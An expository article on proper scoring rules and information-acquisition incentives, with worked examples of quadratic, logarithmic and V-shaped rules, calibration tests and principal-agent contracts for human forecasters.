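# Paying for Information: Scoring Rules and Contracts That Reward Finding Out, Not Only Honest Reporting

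## How a scoring rule makes honest forecasts pay

A scoring rule, announced in advance, pays a forecaster according to the report and the outcome. Weather services use scoring rules to grade forecasts, experimental economists use them to learn what their subjects believe, and statisticians use them to fit models. Much of the theory identifies the rules under which a forecaster does best by reporting honestly. A further question is whether the same payment gives the forecaster enough reason to gather information before reporting. That question belongs to economics as much as to statistics, because gathering information takes time and effort, and usually nobody observes whether the forecaster has done it.

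Suppose a company director asks an analyst for the probability that a planned product will make a profit in its first year. A year after the launch, the accounts will show whether it did. Economists would call the director the principal, who wants information and sets the payment, and the analyst the agent, who can gather the information. How should the director pay the analyst?

An obvious scheme is to pay her the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred, in thousands of dollars, say, but this rewards lying. If she says 70%, she receives 0.70 after a profit and 0.30 after a loss. If she also believes 70%, this honest report earns her 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming to be certain of a profit earns her 0.70 on average. In general, an agent with belief p who reports q expects pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in q, with slope 2p − 1, so her best report is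 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever it is below, and the director learns only which outcome she thinks is more likely. The same thing happens with more than two outcomes. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a forecaster who believes the chances are 70% for sun, 20% for cloud and 10% for rain. She expects 0.54 if she reports those probabilities and 0.70 if she reports that sun is certain.

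Squaring the error cures the fault. Let the director pay 1 − (1 − q)² after a profit and 1 − q² after a loss. An analyst with belief p who reports q now expects

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

Her report affects only the last term, which lowers her expected score by the square of the difference between her report q and her belief p. The reduction is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. If her belief is 0.7, her expected score is 0.79 when she reports 0.7, 0.75 when she reports 0.5, and 0.70 when she reports certainty (q = 1).

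A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. The quadratic rule is strictly proper. A flat fee is proper but not strictly so, because the analyst is paid the same whatever she reports. (Usage varies, and Neyman, for example, calls only strictly proper rules "proper".) Both definitions assume that the analyst cares only about her average payment. If she dislikes risk, she may report a less extreme forecast than she believes.

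### The quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules

The quadratic rule is also called the Brier score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, defined it as a penalty equal to the sum, across the weather categories, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if that category occurred, 0 if not). The penalty runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for certainty in a category that did not occur. Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, and their average penalty was 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to state a 30% chance of rain every time, for an average penalty of 0.42. A forecaster who declared "no rain" with certainty every time would have been right seven times but averaged 0.60.

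The logarithmic rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what happened: ln q after a profit, ln(1 − q) after a loss. These payments are negative and fall without limit as that probability approaches zero, so an agent who gave zero probability to what happened scores minus infinity. Suppose one forecaster gave 1% to an event that then happened, and another gave it 0.1%. Under the quadratic rule above, whose payments span a range of 1, the second forecaster does worse by less than 0.02. Under the logarithmic rule, the second does worse by 2.3, and each further tenfold reduction in the stated probability lowers the payment by another 2.3. Neyman recommends the logarithmic rule to a principal who cares about the difference between unlikely and extremely unlikely. When there are three or more possible outcomes, it is also the only proper rule, up to scale and a constant,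 that depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

The faulty scheme of paying the stated probability gives the agent q after a profit and 1 − q after a loss. The spherical rule divides both payments by √(q² + (1 − q)²). To see why this works, draw the report as an arrow that goes q units across and 1 − q units up. The square root is the arrow's length, so dividing by it leaves only the arrow's direction. If the agent's belief is drawn as an arrow in the same way, her expected payment is the length of the shadow that the belief arrow casts on the direction she reports. The shadow is longest when the two arrows point the same way, which happens only when report and belief are equal. Without the division, she could gain by reporting a longer arrow, since a report of certainty has length 1 and a report of 50% only about 0.71.

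The last column below gives what an agent with belief p expects if she reports it honestly.

| Rule | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Expected score of an honest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 1 − (1 − q)² | 1 − q² | 1 − p(1 − p) |
| Logarithmic | ln q | ln(1 − q) | p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) |
| Spherical | q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) | √(p² + (1 − p)²) |

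Any of these rules remains strictly proper if the principal multiplies it by a positive number or adds a constant. He can also add a bonus that depends only on the outcome, since the agent's report doesn't affect that bonus. So he can choose the size of the payments, but under the logarithmic rule no constant is large enough to keep them all above zero.

### One curve behind each rule

The last column of the table gives the expected score of an agent who reports her belief honestly, as a function of that belief. This expected-score function is usually written G(p). Under the quadratic rule, G is 0.75 at a belief of one half, 0.79 at 0.7, 0.91 at 0.9 and 1 at certainty. The curve is lowest in the middle and rises towards both ends, so an agent who is surer of the answer expects to earn more. It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never passes below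 it.

Every proper rule has a convex G, and the principal can recover the whole rule from that one curve. For a yes/no event, an agent who reports p receives

- G(p) + G′(p)(1 − p) if the event happens,
- G(p) − G′(p)p if it does not,

where G′(p) is the slope of the curve at p. This is the Savage representation, after the statistician Leonard Savage. The quadratic rule gives a quick check. There G(p) = 1 − p + p² and the slope is 2p − 1, and the two lines come to 1 − (1 − p)² and 1 − p², as they should.

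The payments can be read off a graph of G over the interval from 0 to 1. When the agent reports a number, draw­ing the tangent to the curve at that number gives her two possible payments. The tangent's height at the right edge is her payment if the event happens, and its height at the left edge is her payment if it does not. For a report of 0.7 under the quadratic rule, the tangent touches the curve at a height of 0.79 and has a slope of 0.4, so it meets the right edge at 0.91 and the left edge at 0.51. Its height above any probability in between is the expected payment of an agent who believes that probability but reports 0.7. An agent who believes 0.5, for example, gets 0.91 or 0.51 with equal chances, which averages 0.71. If she reported 0.5 honestly, her expected payment would be the height of the curve there, 0.75.

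Properness and convexity amount to the same thing. With two outcomes, each report fixes two payments, so the amount an agent can expect from that report is a straight line when plotted against her belief. Suppose these lines are drawn to touch a convex curve G, each at the belief reported, and to lie on or below it everywhere else. An agent with belief p then expects G(p) if she reports honestly and no more than that if she reports anything else, so the rule is proper. Conversely, under any proper rule, the honest report puts the agent on the highest line at her own belief. G is therefore the upper edge of a collection of straight lines, which is always convex. *Dual Scoring*, a note on how people choose when they face such rules, likens a scoring rule to a menu from which the agent picks by stating a belief, and here the items on the menu are the lines. With three or more outcomes, the lines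 become flat sheets. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove the result for outcomes of any kind by essentially this argument.

A scoring rule is strictly proper when its curve G has no straight stretches. If part of G is straight, the same line touches it all along that part, so every report in that stretch earns the same pair of payments. The zero-one rule, for example, pays 1 if the outcome the agent called more likely occurs and 0 otherwise. Its G is the larger of p and 1 − p, which forms two straight lines that meet in a corner at one half. Someone who believes 0.7 therefore loses nothing by saying 0.9. At the corner, many lines touch the curve without crossing it, and the principal may use any of them to set the payments.

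A convex curve of expected payments is not enough to make a scheme proper. The payments must also match the values, at probabilities 1 and 0, of the line tangent to the curve at the reported probability. Under the scheme that paid the stated probability, an honest agent would expect p² + (1 − p)², which is convex, but the payments don't match the tangent. At a report of 0.7, the tangent gives 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, while the scheme pays 0.70 and 0.30, which is far too lenient to someone who exaggerates and turns out wrong. Paying the tangent's values instead gives the quadratic rule again, with every payment doubled and then reduced by 1.

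### Origins

Brier, who worked at the United States Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters who know the scoring formula may start "hedging" or "playing the system", because working out what a forecast will score is often easier than predicting the weather. The logarithmic rule goes back at least to *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), in which the statistician I. J. Good proposed a method for encouraging accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. In 1956 the computer scientist John McCarthy characterised the proper rules for any finite set of outcomes in "Measures of the value of information". McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had placed the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Savage's 1971 paper made scoring rules a foundation for the theory of subjective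 probability. In the same year, *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters* (Hendrickson and Buehler, 1971) used convex analysis to generalise McCarthy's result. According to the historical sketch in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), Gneiting and Raftery (2007), the published version of their earlier report, gave the complete characterisation.

### The work that the principal cannot see

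Before the analyst researches the launch, she puts its chance of making money in its first year at 0.5, because half of the company's past launches did. This is her prior, her belief before seeing the evidence. She could then spend two weeks interviewing customers and checking the cost estimates. Suppose such research is encouraging for 80% of the products that go on to make a profit and 20% of those that don't. Out of 100 launches, 50 make money, and 40 of those have encouraging research. The other 50 lose money, and 10 of those have encouraging research. So 40 of the 50 launches with encouraging research make money, and an encouraging result raises her belief to 0.8. By the same count, a discouraging result lowers it to 0.2. These are her posteriors, the beliefs she may hold after seeing the evidence.

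The analyst's final estimate depends on her starting estimate as well as on the evidence. Neyman gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for the sick as for the healthy. A positive result raises the probability of disease to only about 1%. The analyst also cannot expect her research to raise or lower her estimate on average, because if she did, she should have changed it already. Her research is equally likely to produce an encouraging result, which moves her estimate to 0.8, or a discouraging one, which moves it to 0.2, and the average of the two is the 0.5 she started with.

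The director does not see the interviews or the spreadsheets. He sees only a forecast and, a year later, a profit or a loss, and he cannot tell from these whether she did the research. She could have typed 0.8 without doing any. A loss would prove little, because one in five products that deserve a forecast of 0.8 will lose money. He therefore cannot write a contract that pays her for doing the research. Economists call this problem moral hazard: a principal cannot directly pay an agent for effort that the principal cannot observe.

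A strictly proper rule removes the temptation to bluff. Under the quadratic rule, an analyst who has done no research and believes 0.5 expects a score of 0.75 if she reports 0.5, and 0.66 if she reports 0.8 as though she had found something, so she does better by admitting that she doesn't know. But properness only compares different reports by an agent whose belief is already fixed. It doesn't determine how much she gains by acquiring a better belief. The quadratic rule is strictly proper whether the director pays it in thousands of dollars or in thousandths of a cent. Chen and Yu (2021) point out in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* that under any proper rule an agent will truthfully report a prediction she has already formed, but the information gain, the extra she can expect to earn by seeing the evidence first, may be too small to make her go and look.

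## Why an honest forecaster may stay uninformed

In the launch example, the analyst expects a score of 0.75 under the quadratic rule if she does no research. Research would take her belief to 0.8 or 0.2, and G is 0.84 at both, so with research she expects 0.84. The information gain is 0.09, which means the rule pays her $90 for research if the director pays $1,000 per point. Two weeks of interviews would cost her far more than that, so she skips them, honestly reports 50% and collects $750.

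An agent who cares only about her average pay and the cost of her effort investigates only if

E[G(posterior)] − G(prior) ≥ cost,

where E[G(posterior)] is the average of G over the posteriors that the evidence can lead to, weighted by their probabilities.

The left-hand side, the expected gain from research, is never negative. With research, the analyst's expected score is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the points on the graph of G above 0.2 and 0.8. Without research, it is the height of the curve there. Because G is convex, the line cannot pass below the curve between those points. The analyst can also ignore the evidence after reading it and report 0.5, which earns her the same 0.75 as before, so having the evidence cannot lower her expected score. Under a strictly proper rule, the gain is positive whenever the evidence might change her belief.

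So if an agent with no other stake in the matter turns down useful evidence under such a rule, she does so because of the money, time or effort needed to get it. An analyst who expects blame for any failure she foresaw may prefer not to look, even when looking would take none of these. Other stakes distort the report itself. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) describes forecasters who shade their forecasts towards the consensus to look well informed, and forecasters in winner-take-all contests who exaggerate to stand out.

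### Honest, calibrated and informative forecasts

Suppose rain falls on 30% of days. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster earns one dollar a day minus her squared error, which is half of Brier's original penalty. If she says 30% every day, she loses 49 cents on wet days and 9 cents on dry ones. Her average loss is 21 cents, so she earns 79 cents a day on average.

She could instead study the pressure charts each morning. They would let her sort the days into two equally large groups, one with a 10% chance of rain and the other with a 50% chance. Her penalty would average 0.09 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, or 0.17 overall, so she would earn an average of 83 cents a day, 4 cents more than without the charts. If studying them takes 5 cents' worth of her time each day, she won't study them.

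The people who use her forecasts may lose much more than a cent as a result. Suppose a builder can cover his site for $10 and loses $25 if rain falls on it uncovered. Covering makes sense only when the chance of rain is above 40%. If the forecast is 30% every day, he never covers the site and loses $7.50 a day on average. With the sorted forecasts, he would cover it on the 50% days, and his average cost would fall to $6.25 a day.

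The forecaster who always says 30% is honest, because she reports what she believes. She is also calibrated, because it does rain on 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance. But her forecasts don't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one. A standard decomposition of the Brier score separates these qualities:

average penalty = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

We compute the terms by grouping the days by forecast. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of rain on the days that received it. Resolution is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency of 30%. Outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, which depends only on the weather. The last forecaster in the table below reads the charts but gives them too much weight.

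| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 30% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Reads the charts, says 10% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Reads the charts, says 0% or 60% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

If the overconfident forecaster believes her own numbers, she is honest but badly calibrated, and she still scores better than the forecaster who never looks at the charts. A forecaster who reads the charts and keeps saying 30% every day is perfectly calibrated, but she is dishonest because she isn't reporting what she believes.

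Other people can repair poor calibration. Anyone who keeps the overconfident forecaster's record will notice that it rains on 10% of the days she calls 0%, and can adjust for it. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, prove that this can be done as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the penalty by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather does. No adjustment of this kind can separate the likely wet days from the likely dry ones when a forecaster always says 30%, because that requires reading the weather charts. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested with the Brier score, and not on calibration alone.

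The value of a forecaster's resolution, meaning how well the forecasts sort the days by outcome, depends on the scoring rule. Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that every proper rule splits into a calibration part and a resolution part. A forecaster who is calibrated by the quadratic measure is calibrated under every bounded proper rule, but two rules can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters has better resolution. Suppose the prior is 50%, and compare a source that always moves the belief to 30% or 70% with one that settles the question 16% of the time and is otherwise useless. The quadratic rule gives a gain of 0.04 for either source. The logarithmic rule gives more for the second (0.111 against 0.082), and the spherical rule gives more for the first (0.054 against 0.047), so an agent who can consult only one source will choose differently under these two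 rules.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

A forecaster who knows the long-run frequency of rain can pass a calibration test by repeating it every day. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), proved that she can pass without knowing even that. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent, Nature, who picks the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed formula, Nature can ruin her record by sending rain whenever the formula gives less than 50% and a dry day whenever it gives 50% or more. But if she picks her forecasts at random, and Nature knows at most the odds of each forecast and not which one she will pick, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies in the long run.

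Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof. Suppose Nature had to announce its plan in advance, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster could then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to, say, the nearest percentage point, and over a long run she would be very nearly calibrated. The minimax theorem says that in a finite zero-sum game where both sides may randomise, neither gains by learning the other's odds in advance. So there must be a randomised way of forecasting that does just as well against every plan, without knowing which one Nature has chosen. Such methods take time to work, because the error in general shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of forecasts, as Gupta and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Faster online calibration without randomization*.

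A good calibration record is therefore no evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the weather. A cleverer test of the same kind wouldn't help either. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost certainly pass such a test, an ignorant forecaster can in principle pass it too. But the calculations may be too hard for her. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that is quick to run, but that she could pass only with an efficient way to factor large numbers, which most experts think is unlikely to exist.

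Despite the theorem, an informed forecaster still scores better than an uninformed one under a scoring rule. In the rain example, the randomising forecaster's penalty would settle at about 0.21, while a colleague who read the charts would have a lower penalty of 0.17. But if the randomising forecaster is the only one, nobody can tell from her score whether she neglected the charts or the charts contained nothing useful. Foster and Vohra therefore consider proper scoring rules good for comparing two forecasters but poor for validating one.

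### Why weak evidence earns so little

Suppose that evidence moves the agent's belief from the prior p to a nearby posterior x. If G is smooth, then

G(x) ≈ G(p) + G′(p)(x − p) + ½G″(p)(x − p)²,

where G″ measures how sharply the curve bends. Now average over the posteriors. The middle term vanishes, because the posteriors average out to the prior, and what remains is

information gain ≈ ½ × G″(prior) × variance of the posterior.

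Under the quadratic rule, G″ is 2 everywhere, so the formula is exact and the gain equals the variance. If the forecaster is calibrated, this variance is her resolution. The charts move the forecast by 20 percentage points in either direction, so the variance is 0.2² = 0.04 and the gain is 4 cents. Evidence that moved the forecast a tenth as far, by 2 points, would earn a hundredth as much, or 0.04 cents.

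This can stop a forecaster from starting research at all. Suppose each point of movement in the forecast costs her 0.15 cents' worth of time. Moving it by 20 points then costs 3 cents and earns 4, but moving it by 10 points costs 1.5 cents and earns only 1. She loses money on any move smaller than 15 points, so she will do either a good deal of research or none.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz described this pattern in 1984 for decisions in general. Under their conditions, a very small amount of information is worth nothing at the margin, so unless information is useless, its value must grow at an increasing rate over some range. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, working paper 2001, final version 2002) examines when this holds. Roughly, the agent's best action must change only gradually as her belief moves away from the prior,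 and the evidence must become informative only gradually as she spends more on it.

The first condition fails for someone who is exactly undecided. At a 40% chance of rain, the builder doesn't care whether he covers the site, so even a faint hint can decide it for him, and the hint's value rises in proportion to its strength. At 30%, a faint hint wouldn't change what he does, so it is worth nothing. Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues tested this on students in Guatemala and the United States in *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* The students guessed the colour of a jar in which 60 of the 100 balls had that colour. They saw four balls free and could buy up to five more. A student who has seen three red balls and one blue gains nothing by buying one or two, since even two blues would only produce a tie. A student who has seen two reds, with two free balls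 still to come, is also 69% confident in red, but a single extra ball could change the guess if both free balls turn out blue. As the theory predicts, students who leaned towards one colour bought more when they expected further free balls. Students who had seen an even split bought less when they expected more.

The second condition fails when more effort raises the chance of learning the whole truth. If each hour in an archive adds five percentage points to the chance of finding a document that settles the question, the variance of the posterior grows in proportion to the hours, and the first hour earns as much as any other. Small amounts of research can also have a positive marginal value when the agent takes independent noisy measurements, a common model of a consumer learning about a product's quality. Chade and Schlee admit that economists know very little about which description of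 research fits which case. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, finds that information has diminishing returns throughout under one natural measure of its amount, but almost never does under another. Weak evidence always earns little under a smooth rule, but whether the first hour of work is wasted depends on how far that hour can move the agent's belief.

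### Why the principal cannot always pay more

The principal could multiply all the payments. If the rain forecaster's pay doubles, reading the charts is worth 8 cents to her, and she reads them. But her average pay also doubles, to $1.66 a day, though the extra work costs her only 5 cents. To offset this, the principal could charge her a fee of $1.60 a day. She would then come out 1 cent ahead if she read the charts and 2 cents behind if she didn't, so she would accept the job only if she meant to do the work. By combining larger payments with a fee, he can make the incentive as strong as he likes at almost no expense, which is why Chen and Yu call the search for the best rule meaningless unless something bounds the scores.

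In practice, several constraints can prevent the principal from multiplying the payments. If payments must stay between zero and one dollar, the quadratic rule can't be scaled up, because it already uses that whole range. A budget limits the average payment, and the principal can get around that limit only by charging the fee. The fee requires a forecaster who can lose money. If she says 10% and it rains, she would receive 38 cents and owe the $1.60 fee. If her pay can't fall below zero, the principal can't collect the difference.

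Contracts that can impose losses can also screen out the ignorant experts studied in the calibration literature. *Redeeming Falsifiability?* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2023) studies a contract that pays an expert 250 in advance, asks her to name which of two outcomes will not happen, and fines her 600 if it does. An expert who can spend 50 on a test that is right three times in four expects a profit of at least 50, whatever she believed beforehand. An expert who cannot learn anything, and who judges the contract by its worst case, can do no better than name an outcome at random. She expects to lose 50, so she declines. For this to work, the fine must be large compared with the cost of learning, and the expert must be able to pay it.

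When payments must stay between zero and a fixed maximum, the principal can still change the shape of G, the expected-score function. The gain from weak evidence depends on how sharply G bends at the prior. Under a V-shaped rule, G consists of two straight lines that meet at the prior, so all of its bend is there.

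## The strongest rule for one costly piece of evidence

When every payment must lie between 0 and 1 and the agent decides only whether to look at the evidence, the best V-shaped rule gives her at least as strong a reason to look as any other proper rule. Li, Hartline and colleagues proved this in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2022, first posted in 2020) and worked out which V is best.

The problem came from the researchers' own teaching. *Mechanism Design for the Classroom* (Hartline, 2023) describes courses in which students review one another's homework and teaching assistants mark about a fifth of it. The instructor grades a student's review by comparing it with the assistant's mark. The quadratic rule, an obvious choice for this, gives 1 minus the squared error, which is very lenient. Hartline writes that grading peer reviews with proper scoring rules "is horrible!" A student who gives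 a submission 0.8 out of 1 when the assistant gives it 0.3 still earns 0.75. If the class average is 0.8, she can give every submission 0.8 without opening any, and she earns 0.99 on one that deserves 0.7.

In the model of Li and colleagues, effort is all or nothing. An agent who makes no effort keeps her prior, which the principal also knows. If she makes the effort, she sees the evidence and moves to one of several posteriors. The outcome can be a yes/no event or a number between 0 and 1, such as a grade. When it is a number, she reports the value she expects. Among all proper rules with payments between 0 and 1, the designer seeks the one with the largest information gain. The designer doesn't need to know the agent's cost of effort to choose this rule. She works whenever the gain exceeds her cost, so the rule with the largest gain is the most likely to get her to work.

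The cap stops the designer from scaling up the payments, but he must also compare the informed agent's score with the uninformed agent's. If he kept the cap but tried only to maximize the informed agent's score, he could pay 0.99 plus a hundredth of the quadratic score. The analyst in the launch example would then earn 0.9984 with research, close to the maximum, but 0.9975 without it. If a full score is worth $1,000, her research earns her an extra 90 cents.

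Write m for the prior (or, if the outcome is a number, the value the agent expects before looking) and r for the posterior. Li and colleagues prove that the best rule is V-shaped at m, and that its information gain is

E[max(r − m, 0)] / max(m, 1 − m).

The numerator is the average amount by which the evidence raises the agent's belief, counting zero whenever the evidence lowers it. Rises and falls balance on average, so this is half the average distance that her belief moves. For a yes/no event, the denominator is the prior probability of the likelier outcome. When the prior is 0.5, the gain equals the average distance moved. The launch analyst's research moves her belief up or down by 0.3, so the best rule pays her $300 for it, compared with $90 under the quadratic rule. The gain is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when the prior is 0.5 and the evidence reveals the outcome with certainty.

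### Why two straight lines win

For any rule that respects the cap, we can replace the graph of G with two straight lines that join its points at 0, the prior and 1. Because G is convex, the lines never pass below its graph, and they meet it at the prior. An informed agent therefore expects at least as much as before and an uninformed agent expects exactly as much, so the gain from being informed does not fall.

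The payments also stay within the cap. If the event happens, the agent who reported 1 gets the most, and her payment is the height of the graph at the right edge, which hasn't moved. The agent who reported 0 gets the least. Her payment is set by the line that touches the graph at the left edge, and equals that line's height at the right edge. The new line falls no more steeply than the old tangent, so she gets at least as much as before. The same reasoning covers the payments when the event doesn't happen.

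For the quadratic rule with a prior of 0.5, the three heights are 1, 0.75 and 1. Suppose the evidence moves the belief to 0.4 or 0.6 with equal chances. The quadratic rule gains 0.01, and the V through its three points gains 0.05. Under this V, a report above one half pays 1 if the event happens and 0.5 if it doesn't, and a report below one half does the reverse. The lowest payment is 0.5, so the designer can stretch the V until the payments are 1 and 0, which doubles the gain to 0.10.

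The location of the bend in G also explains the result. A given amount of bend adds most to the gain when it sits exactly at the prior. For a prior of 0.5, the best V and the quadratic curve have the same total bend, since the slope of each rises from −1 to 1 across the interval. The V puts all of its bend at 0.5, while the quadratic rule spreads it evenly. Four fifths of the quadratic rule's bend therefore lies below 0.4 or above 0.6, where it adds nothing to the gain because the evidence never moves the agent's belief that far. The numerator in the formula is the gain per unit of bend at the prior, and 1/max(m, 1 − m) is the most bend that the cap allows there.

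The posteriors affect the size of the gain, but the best rule depends only on m. The director can therefore offer the analyst the strongest possible incentive knowing only that half of past launches made money, even if he has no idea how much her interviews might reveal.

### The rule as a choice between two bets

Since G has only two straight pieces, the agent chooses between only two pairs of payments. The principal in effect offers her two bets that look equally good to someone who hasn't seen the evidence. Evidence in either direction makes one bet better than the other, and that difference is her reward for looking.

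With a prior of 0.5, the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and one that pays 1 if it doesn't. Without the evidence, she wins half the time. If the evidence moves her probability to 0.4 or 0.6, she bets on the likelier outcome and wins 60% of the time, so her expected payment rises by 0.10.

With a lopsided prior, paying 1 for a correct guess can give the agent no incentive to gather evidence. Suppose the prior is 0.9 and the evidence moves her belief to 0.8 or 1.0 with equal chances. She guesses "yes" whether or not she looks, and whatever she finds. She is right 90% of the time either way, so the evidence earns her nothing. The corner of this rule's G is at 0.5, and both posteriors are above it.

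The best rule moves the corner to 0.9 by letting her choose between a bet that pays 1 if the answer is "no" and one that pays 1/9 if it is "yes". At a belief of 0.9, each bet is worth 0.10. If the evidence lowers her belief to 0.8, the "no" bet is worth 0.20 and the "yes" bet only 0.089, so she takes the "no" bet. If the evidence makes her certain of "yes", she takes the "yes" bet and earns 0.111. On average she earns 0.156 with the evidence and 0.10 without it, a gain of about 0.056.

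Her belief moves by 0.1, as it did when the prior was 0.5, but the gain is little more than half as large because the "yes" bet can pay no more than 1/9. If it paid more, an agent who hadn't looked would prefer it, and the two bets would no longer be worth the same at the prior. So in the outcome that occurs nine times out of ten, the principal can use only a ninth of the range of payments that the cap allows.

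The same rule would get the rain forecaster to study the charts, which she ignored because studying them cost her 5 cents a day and earned her only 4. With rain on 30% of days, the best rule pays her a dollar if it rains after she forecasts a chance above 30%, and 43 cents if it stays dry after she forecasts a chance below 30%. Studying the charts now raises her average pay by 14 cents a day, to 44 cents, which is still less than the 79 cents she used to collect for saying 30% every morning.

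| Prior | Posteriors | Gain, quadratic rule | Gain, best V-shaped rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 or 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 or 1 | 0.01 | 0.056 |
| 0.9 | 0 or 1 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The V-shaped rule has its largest advantage when the evidence is weak, because its gain shrinks in proportion to the distance the belief moves, while the quadratic rule's gain shrinks with the square of that distance. In the last row, the evidence settles a question whose answer was already fairly clear, and the quadratic rule does nearly as well.

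The gain also depends on whether the principal limits every payment or only the agent's expected payment. *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) compares this result with one for the second case, where G must lie between 0 and 1 but single payments need not. The best rule is again a V with its corner at the prior, but its height is now 0 there and 1 at both ends. With a prior of 0.9 and posteriors of 0.8 and 1.0, the gain rises to 0.56, ten times as much. The "yes" bet now pays the agent 1 if she is right and costs her 9 if she is wrong, so the principal needs an agent who can afford to lose 9.

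### An earlier result, with a different aim

Zermeño Vallés (2012), in *Essays on the Principal-Expert Problem*, had already found that a choice between two one-sided bets could be the best contract. He studies an expert who cares only about his average pay and effort, and whose pay cannot fall below zero. In one example, a gambler hires the expert to advise him on a basketball game between the Celtics and the Lakers. The best contract lets the expert choose, after doing his research, between a payment he receives only if the Celtics win and one he receives only if the Lakers win.

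Li and colleagues credit a 2011 version of Zermeño's work with the V-shaped result and explain how theirs differs. Zermeño assumes the principal knows what effort costs and looks for the rule that gets a given amount of effort from the expert at the lowest average payment. Li and colleagues look for the rule that gives the strongest incentive within a cap, and don't require the principal to know the cost.

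The two aims are compatible because the theorem of Li and colleagues leaves the principal some freedom to save money. Adding a bonus that depends only on the outcome doesn't change the gain. In the example with a prior of 0.9, the principal could add 0.44 to both bets whenever the answer is "yes". Every payment would still lie between 0 and 1, and the incentive would be just as strong, but he would pay an uninformed agent 0.50 on average instead of 0.10. The bets of 1 and 1/9 are the cheapest version that never requires the agent to pay.

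Zermeño Vallés also noticed that, oddly, the expert under these contracts may advise the gambler to bet on one team while choosing to be paid only if the other team wins. The agent whose belief falls from 0.9 to 0.8 is in the same position. She still thinks "yes" is four times as likely as "no", but honestly reporting 0.8 commits her to a bet on "no". This is harmless as long as everybody understands that the bet shows which way the evidence moved her belief, not which outcome she expects.

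### When the principal has the prior slightly wrong

The designer may have to estimate the prior, perhaps from the average of past outcomes. Li and colleagues show that if the estimate is off by no more than a small amount ε, the V-shaped rule built on it loses at most 3ε of the gain. They conclude that a modest number of past observations is enough.

That guarantee is useful when the evidence is strong but much less so when it is weak, which is where the V-shaped rule was supposed to help most. In the example with a prior of 0.5 and posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6, suppose the principal puts the corner at 0.45. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 0.15, which is more than the whole gain of 0.10, and the actual gain falls to 0.045. With the corner at 0.40, the gain falls to zero, because the agent does just as well by taking the "yes" bet whatever she finds. The quadratic rule still gains 0.01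 in each case because it doesn't use the prior. The principal must therefore know the prior with an error well below the distance the evidence can move the agent's belief, and a principal who can't do that may be better off with a smooth rule.

### The price in exact probabilities

Every V-shaped rule is proper but not strictly proper, including the zero-one rule, which is the best V when the prior is 0.5. Wang and Yu explain that a false report doesn't lower the agent's expected payment if it lies on the same side of the corner as the agent's belief. If it lies on the other side, the expected loss depends on how far the belief is from the corner, regardless of the size of the misstatement. The rule therefore rewards the agent for naming the right side of the prior but pays nothing extra for the right number.

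An agent who hasn't looked has even more freedom. Both bets are worth the same to her, so she can report anything. If the launch analyst bluffs with a report of 0.8, she now loses nothing, whereas she would have lost 0.09 under the quadratic rule. This rule gives her a much stronger incentive to do the research, but if she skips it, she has no reason to say so.

Whether this hurts the principal depends on what the evidence can show and on what he has to decide. If the charts lead only to a 10% or a 50% chance of rain, and he knows this, he can infer a 50% chance from any forecast above 30%. But suppose the charts separate the wetter days into two equal groups, one with a 35% chance of rain and the other with a 65% chance. The builder from the earlier example wants to cover his site only when the chance is above 40%. A forecaster who calls all of these days 50% loses nothing under the V-shaped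 rule. The builder then pays $10 to cover his site on the 35% days, when leaving it open would cost him $8.75 on average.

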